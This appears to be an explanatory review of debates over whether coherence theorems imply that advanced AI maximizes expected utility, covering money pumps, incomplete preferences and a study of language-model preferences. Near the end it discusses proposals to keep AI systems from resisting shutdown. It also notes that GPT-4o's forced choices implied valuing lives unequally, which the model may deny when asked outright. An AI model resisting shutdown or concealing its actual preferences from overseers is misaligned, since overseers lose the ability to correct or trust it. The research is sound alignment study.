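Another problem is private information. Suppose a bookmaker spends 60 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if a horse wins, then hears that the horse is lame and sells the ticket for 40 cents. An observer who doesn't know about the tip sees the bookmaker change their mind for no apparent reason and take a certain loss of 20 cents, though the bookmaker has done nothing foolish. Wentworth says the known theorems can't handle side channels like this tip.

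Wentworth considers the treatment of learning a more general weakness. In Yudkowsky's ticket example, a trader charges $0.70 for a bet on R that is called off unless Q happens. Today's price for that bet doesn't determine what the trader will charge for a plain bet on R tomorrow, after learning that Q has happened, and Wentworth doesn't think the theorems show that the two prices must match. He credits Demski with developing this point. So the arguments are decent support for using probabilities and expected utility at any one time, but they give much weaker support for a particular way of updating beliefs.

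Finally, the theorems assume that resources exist. Wentworth thinks instrumental convergence (the idea that agents with very different goals tend to find the same things useful) is a strong reason to expect resources to matter to any agent with a large effect on the world. But this argument is separate from the theorems and has "highly nontrivial steps".

Wentworth also finds other foundations for probability, including Cox's theorem, much stronger than the coherence theorems, but he says they have no bearing on agents or utilities. If Wentworth is right, Cox's theorem, which Yudkowsky cites, supports the essay's conclusion about probability but not its conclusion about expected utility.

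### His sketch of a better theorem

Given these gaps, Wentworth doesn't think any particular theorem is the real justification for expected utility. Like Yudkowsky, he is impressed that so many different results support similar conclusions, and he takes this as a clue that the real coherence theorem is still undiscovered. He expects it to show that a system behaves like a market whose members each maximize expected utility, and not like one big maximizer. It would also have to handle side channels and derive what it means to update on new information.

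Wentworth's main hint is that resources should come out of the theorem as a result. An agent might make decisions in several contexts that barely affect one another, except through a small amount of summary information. For example, a family's spending on food and its spending on holidays might affect each other almost entirely through the bank balance. The balance is the summary, so it is the resource. A family that doesn't waste money on food keeps as many holiday options open as it can, and how it divides money between the two shows how it trades them off. Wentworth would interpret those trade-offs as something like utility.

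This is a guess about the form of a proof, and his toy theorem of 2024 is not yet that proof.

### The exchange with Shah

Shah replied that he had read the whole essay carefully before writing his critique and still stood by his objections. He had discussed VNM because it was the best understood of the theorems and the one he saw people misuse most often in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He didn't know the formal statements of the other theorems, but was about 98% confident that none would change his mind.

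He agreed that the theorems constrain an agent's behaviour if it has resources, doesn't care how it uses them, and cares about other things they can affect. But he complained that people add these assumptions without saying so. He thought this had happened in one talk on the subject, and that such presentations had misled many people, himself included, into thinking that simple axioms imply AI risk.

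He therefore planned to vote against putting the essay in an alignment section of the book unless someone rewrote it to explain why coherence matters for alignment, but he would support including it elsewhere. He likes coherence arguments and uses them in his decisions, and a similar puzzle was a big part of why he began working on alignment.

Wentworth called Shah's line about rationalizing all behaviour as utility maximization "wildly misleading". He argued that it holds only if we choose a trivial notion of outcomes, such as universe-histories, and that it works less well once we specify what a system would have done in other circumstances. Shah conceded that the line is misleading out of context, but he hadn't found another way to make his point. He also accepted the point about other circumstances, and said he might retitle his essay "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk". But he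 didn't see how to use such information in an argument that assumes only that an AI is intelligent, because you have to study a particular system to know what it would do in other circumstances.

Wentworth's example was the bacterium *E. coli*, which has to use limited resources efficiently as it swims in search of food. He expected coherence theorems to yield real predictions about it. Those predictions might be wrong, in which case we would learn something about the bacterium or the theorems. Shah agreed, saying that it is often obvious what counts as a limited resource when you study a particular system, and that he objected only to the abstract argument. Wentworth said the two were "basically aligned", though he still thought many readers had drawn too strong a lesson from Shah. Shah felt better than before about including the essay in an alignment book, but still opposed it overall.

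Wentworth didn't want the essay in an alignment section either, for a different reason. He thought a biologist who read it might try applying the theorems to cells, but would be less likely to find it under a heading about AI.

### Whether to include it

The essay drew three reviews. One reviewer thought including it would be "quite misleading", because so much criticism of using coherence theorems to make predictions about advanced AI was unanswered. The reviewer found Wentworth's point about resources reasonable but saw it as a different kind of argument from Yudkowsky's, because it relies on things like economic incentives. When criticising a proposal for AI that accepts human correction, Yudkowsky had claimed that deference is an unnatural form for thinking to take. The reviewer asked how anyone could derive such a specific claim from the theorems.

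Daniel Filan replied that he didn't see Yudkowsky basing that claim on coherence theorems. He also suggested that thinking uses computational resources, so effective thinking will generally avoid wasting them. Ngo, who replied for the critical side, asked how this would have helped someone predict how monkeys would evolve. He also asked what the essay was arguing for if coherence is compatible with deference. A partial answer is that Yudkowsky meant the essay as an introduction to expected utility, and such an introduction can be useful even if it does little to predict how a mind works inside.

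The user ESRogs thought the essay belonged in the collection even if it was mistaken. He considers John Searle's Chinese Room argument, a famous case against machine understanding, wrong and misleading, but wouldn't leave it off a list of important works in the philosophy of mind. Ngo found this plausible, but noted that the essay dated from 2017 and its ideas from even earlier, while a review of 2019 should reflect something like current thinking. Another user worried that printing it without a counterpoint would suggest that it was true. Shah also wanted the Review to focus on what is true and useful, but was happy to defer to the organisers, who had published no voting criteria to settle the matter.

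The remaining reviewer dismissed the objections in the comments and worried instead about the writing. The essay is long and methodical, and the reviewer, who already knew its points, found it hard to judge whether it would teach them to anyone else. A user called Vaniver had a similar doubt because the comments suggested that many readers had missed the point. The reviewer offered a much shorter version: an agent without consistent utilities has inconsistent ones, so someone can sell it a Dutch book. The gap that Achmiz had noticed is easier to see in this version, which overlooks that an agent might lack a preference between two options rather than have conflicting preferences.

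### The result

88 people voted on 116 posts, and 61 of the voters had at least 1,000 karma. The essay isn't among the top 15 posts that *2019 Review* lists as ranked by those 61 voters. Some voters said afterwards that they hadn't voted on many alignment posts because they couldn't judge them, though another user found that posts about AI had received about as many votes as the rest.

Shah's critique had done better a year earlier. According to *2018 Review*, 59 people voted on 75 posts in the first Review, and the critique made both the overall top 15 and the top ten of the 20 posts about AI. The comparison is rough because the two essays were never on the same ballot. A typical post in the first Review received votes from about 17 people, and a few moderately strong votes could move it ten places. Voters also did not have to choose between the two positions. Shah supported printing Yudkowsky's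 essay as long as it was not presented as work on alignment.

The moderators treated the votes as a major input when choosing essays for the book, but made the final decision themselves. They printed Yudkowsky's essay in *The Engines of Cognition*, a set of four volumes called *Trust*, *Modularity*, *Incentives* and *Failure*. It is in *Modularity*, alongside pieces on biological circuits, distributed teams and AI, one of them by Shah. None of the volumes is devoted to alignment.

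## Whether avoiding losses requires expected utility

The moderator who curated Yudkowsky's essay in 2019 had wanted someone to spend serious time on completeness, the axiom that rules out options an agent can't compare. The philosopher Elliott Thornley did so in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He reconstructs the argument he thinks Yudkowsky and others rely on:

1. Coherence theorems show that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
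2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximizing expected utility.

Shah had mostly asked what follows from the argument's conclusion, while Thornley denies its first premise. He thinks no theorem shows that avoiding losses requires maximizing expected utility, and that anyone could have discovered this by looking up the theorems people cite.

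His appendix quotes fourteen works, starting with a 2007 paper by Omohundro. It quotes Yudkowsky's claim that if we can't view your behaviour as fitting expected utility, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot." It also quotes Wentworth's review, Grace's essay and Shah's critique, so people on both sides of the earlier dispute had repeated the premise. Yudkowsky admits that his own demonstrations aren't proofs, which makes his argument depend more on the professional theorems he mentions.

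### What the theorems assume

The VNM theorem takes probabilities as given, assumes four axioms, and derives a utility function. It does not show whether an agent that breaks the axioms loses anything as a result. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), a short explainer, uses "representation theorem" for results of this kind, which assume something about preferences and prove that expected utility can represent them.

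Leonard Savage's theorem, from the 1950s, doesn't assume probabilities. The agent ranks acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. Savage assumes that this ranking is complete and transitive and meets several other conditions. One is that states in which two acts have the same outcome don't affect which act is better. From these assumptions he derives both probabilities and utilities. Roughly, someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows must think rain more likely. But this is still a representation theorem, and it doesn't involve dominated strategies.

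Wald's complete class theorem is the best candidate because it is about dominance. Suppose a farmer must choose a crop before knowing the weather. Rice is worth 8 to him in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, millet is worth 0 and 8, and beans are worth 3 either way. He could toss a coin between rice and millet, which has an expected value of 4 in both kinds of year, so the coin toss dominates beans. Beans also never maximize expected utility. If p is the probability of a wet year, rice has an expected value of 8p and millet 8(1 − p), and the larger of these is always at least 4. If beans were worth 5 instead, nothing would dominate them, and they would be the best choice for a farmer who puts the chance of a wet year between 3/8 and 5/8. The theorem generalizes this result. A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that are all above zero.

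So Wald derives the probabilities, as Yudkowsky wanted, but he takes the farmer's utilities as given. Counting the coin toss as worth 4 also assumes that the farmer already values known chances by their expected utility. Thornley points out that the theorem doesn't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences, and in the comments he traced where the proof would break down. Without completeness, there is no single number for each outcome, so a policy no longer corresponds to a point like (5, 5). Without points, nobody can draw the line that separates a policy from those that would dominate it, and the slope of this line gives the probabilities.

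Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem don't show this either, because they concern only degrees of belief. Thornley is therefore right that none of the cited theorems states that avoiding losses requires maximizing expected utility. This leaves open whether a money pump argument could supply the missing assumption.

### A money pump for completeness

Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still can't choose when the egg comes with a dollar. This person prefers the egg with the dollar (A) to the egg alone (A-minus), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them.

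The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the money pump in 1997. The agent starts with A, and its preferences allow it to trade A for B and then B for A-minus, which is A less a dollar. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A-minus and refuse the second trade.

However, the agent doesn't have to make both trades. Thornley suggests a rule that it never choose anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A for the album (B), it refuses A-minus. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

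He proves that the rule never forces such an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could force it to act against its preferences only if Y is forbidden for being worse than X, and the remaining option, Z, is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is then also worse than X. The agent would have foreseen that both later options were worse than X, so it would have kept X.

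The rule requires an agent to remember what it has given up. Two agents with the same preferences might both hold the album and be offered an egg. The one that previously gave up an egg and a dollar must refuse, while the other may accept. Afterwards, the first agent looks as if it prefers the album to the egg, so an observer who arrives late won't see that its preferences are incomplete.

Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four VNM axioms. According to Thornley, Gustafsson holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, so taking A-minus over B is never irrational, even for an agent that gave up A. But making both trades is irrational, so the first trade must be the irrational one. Gustafsson concludes that an agent should never give up A for a choice between A-minus and B, and uses this to build a money pump that incomplete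 preferences compel the agent to enter.

The idea that lost options shouldn't matter is a reasonable view about rationality, and it also makes independence attractive in the Allais problem. But predicting how AI will behave requires the stronger claim that advanced systems will in fact ignore options they have passed up, and Thornley's rule gives them a reason not to. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

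Thornley's assumption that agents foresee the trades they will be offered is easier to challenge. A commenter described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but can't compare A with C. It picks C over A, pays a penny to upgrade to B, and pays another to upgrade to A. Taking A at once would have saved it two pennies. Thornley replied that an agent that knew about the later offers would take A at the start. But he had become less convinced that advanced AI will know its trades in advance, and accepted that without this knowledge there may be reason to expect transitive preferences. His proof about the rule also assumes foresight, since an agent without it can give up X and then find itself with only worse options.

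### Replies from Shah and Yudkowsky

Shah replied with a small theorem about an agent that has a price for moving from any possible world to any other. Suppose the agent never loses money overall on a series of moves that ends where it began. Then if it would pay to go from a first world to a second, and from the second to a third, it would require payment to go from the third back to the first. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it only rules out circular preferences. It also assumes completeness, as Shah noted, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds.

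Shah agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but he thought the definition was odd, since any English summary of a theorem omits some of its assumptions. He thought the point about completeness was essentially the one he had made in 2018, that no coherence argument requires an agent to have preferences at all. Another commenter compared Thornley's title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Thornley didn't mind if people called VNM a coherence theorem. That part of the dispute is about words, but under either definition the first premise of the argument is false unless completeness is added to it.

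Yudkowsky thought Thornley had failed to distinguish representation theorems from coherence theorems, and offered to fill the gap. Whenever an agent can't compare two goods, he would swap one for the other in whichever direction helped complete a money pump. He reasoned that the agent shouldn't object, because it has no preference between them. He would then rely on the complete class theorem for the rest of the argument. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule objects to the trade that would complete the pump.

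Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete case of an agent doing something incoherent without being dominated. He suspected that Thornley's agents were like rocks, which avoid domination only because they want nothing. Thornley answered that a rock counts as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete. A commenter came closer to what Yudkowsky had asked for, with an agent that prefers one bundle of fruit to another only if it has more of one fruit and no less of the other, counting apples and bananas. Suppose it starts with 3 apples and 1 banana and swaps them for 1 apple and 3 bananas. It then refuses to swap those for 2 apples and 1 banana, because that is worse than the bundle it started with. No utility function represents its preferences, yet it hasn't wasted any fruit. The commenter asked what advantage an expected-utility maximizer would have over it.

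### Committees and contracts

Wentworth has argued on both sides of this question. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he imagined a system that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom, so it won't trade either for the other. He explained such a system as a committee whose members each maximize a utility function and which trades only if every member gains. The committee can't trade its way back to where it started, because each trade makes every member better off, yet no single utility function describes it. He thought financial markets work like this, and he raised the same puzzle about representative agents again in his review.

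Nate Soares of MIRI later convinced him that such a committee does waste something. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, explain the reason with two people who must share a pizza and rate the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get a few random offers to replace whatever pizza they have, and either can veto a trade. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

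Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up the veto that blocks this route. If one kind of offer is much more common than the other, giving up the vetoes outright might be a bad deal for one of them, so each gives up his veto only with some probability, chosen so that the overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. For example, suppose that without the contract they would end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 20%. If the contract moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, the chances become 20%, 30% and 30%, and both John and David gain 0.1 in expected utility.

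Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. If no three options are related this way, treating the system as indifferent between options it can't compare gives a consistent ranking. They conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, by contract, by precommitment or by changing itself.

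They present this as a sketch and list its problems. The two diners ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. They may also disagree about which offers are coming, and the value of holding a mushroom pizza changes if people turn up offering sausage for it. The sketch also produces only a ranking of toppings, which falls short of expected utility because a ranking alone doesn't determine choices between gambles.

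Wentworth returned to the subject because of a competition entry in which Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) develops the proposal to train agents to have no preference between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time. Such an agent could still care about doing its work well, but it wouldn't give up anything to delay or hasten its own shutdown. The design may not work if agents tend to complete their preferences.

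Sami Petersen argued in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that such agents are possible. His agent compares whole plans, while Thornley's rule covers only options the agent has already turned down. The difference matters when an agent has A and could trade it for B, then trade B for A-plus, a slightly better version of A. An agent that keeps A misses a sure gain without breaking Thornley's rule as worded, because it hasn't previously turned anything down. Petersen's agent rejects the plan of keeping A because another available plan ends with A-plus.

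Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, by its own preferences. Instead of full transitivity, he assumes only that when options form a circle, each at least as good as the next, none is strictly preferred to the next. The result also holds under uncertainty. If the agent reasons backwards from its later choices, the result holds even when the chance of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

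This changes the pizza example's starting point more than it refutes the example. A contract can improve on Wentworth and Lorell's committee because the committee judges each trade separately. An agent that compares whole plans already has that gain. Petersen asked for a precommitment that the agent itself would strictly prefer, rather than one that its imagined members would negotiate, and said his results rule out such a precommitment.

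An agent that follows Petersen's rule might still end up behaving as if its preferences were complete, a worry he calls "trammelling". He answers it with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but at the start it could have gone either way. He also considers agents that don't know what choices lie ahead. For the cases he analyses, he proves that if no new options appear, the agent completes none of its preferences. If new ones do appear, the number of options it can't compare limits how far it can complete them.

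A commenter on Petersen's essay objected that this only moves all the trammelling to the beginning. The objection has some merit. If John and David can choose between plans by tossing coins, any plan they can't both improve on maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, for the same geometrical reason as in the farmer's case. Anyone watching them carry it out could take them for a single maximizer. Their preferences are still incomplete in that they might have chosen other plans, and this can still matter for a design like Thornley's, which aims to give the agent no reason to pay for one plan over another.

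Another commenter accepted Petersen's result but argued that anyone who can build his agent can just as easily build one with complete preferences, which needs no special rule and will often be simpler. If so, we might expect training to produce complete preferences even though the mathematics doesn't require them.

### Preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or some AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. They showed 18 open and 5 proprietary models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so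 they asked only about a subset chosen to be informative.

They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a spread σ, and fitted these numbers to the answers with the formula

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal averages give a 50% chance, and a difference that is large compared with the spreads gives a chance near 0 or 100%.

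Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. A single utility function predicted the larger models' answers more accurately, and their utilities for gambles were closer to the expected utility of the possible results. Asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities stayed similar across seven languages and several ways of wording the question.

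This is good evidence that the larger models avoid circular preferences. It is weaker evidence about completeness, because a model that can answer only "A" or "B" can't indicate that it is unable to compare two options. Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness by how confidently a model chooses, but an agent can consistently pick the same one of two options it can't compare. Sometimes a model answers "A" whichever outcome comes first. The researchers argue that this is how models express indifference, and they average the two orders to get 50%, but a model that couldn't compare the outcomes would give the same answers.

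Their formula can also hide a gap in the model's preferences. For example, a kayak could have an average utility of 1 and a kayak plus some cash an average of 2, each with a spread of 0.3, while a horse has an average of 1.5 and a spread of 5. The formula then predicts that the model chooses the kayak with cash over the kayak alone about 99% of the time, but chooses almost evenly between the horse and either kayak. This is the same pattern as in the egg and album example. The utility model fits it well, but treats the gap as noise in the horse's utility.

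A model's forced choices can also conflict with its answers to direct questions. GPT-4o's forced choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked outright. A test for circular preferences doesn't count this as an inconsistency, because it uses only the forced choices.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its trend with scale is more informative about current systems than the specific figures. A more direct test of completeness would be to find pairs of options on which a model is evenly split, improve one option slightly, and check whether the model now reliably chooses it.
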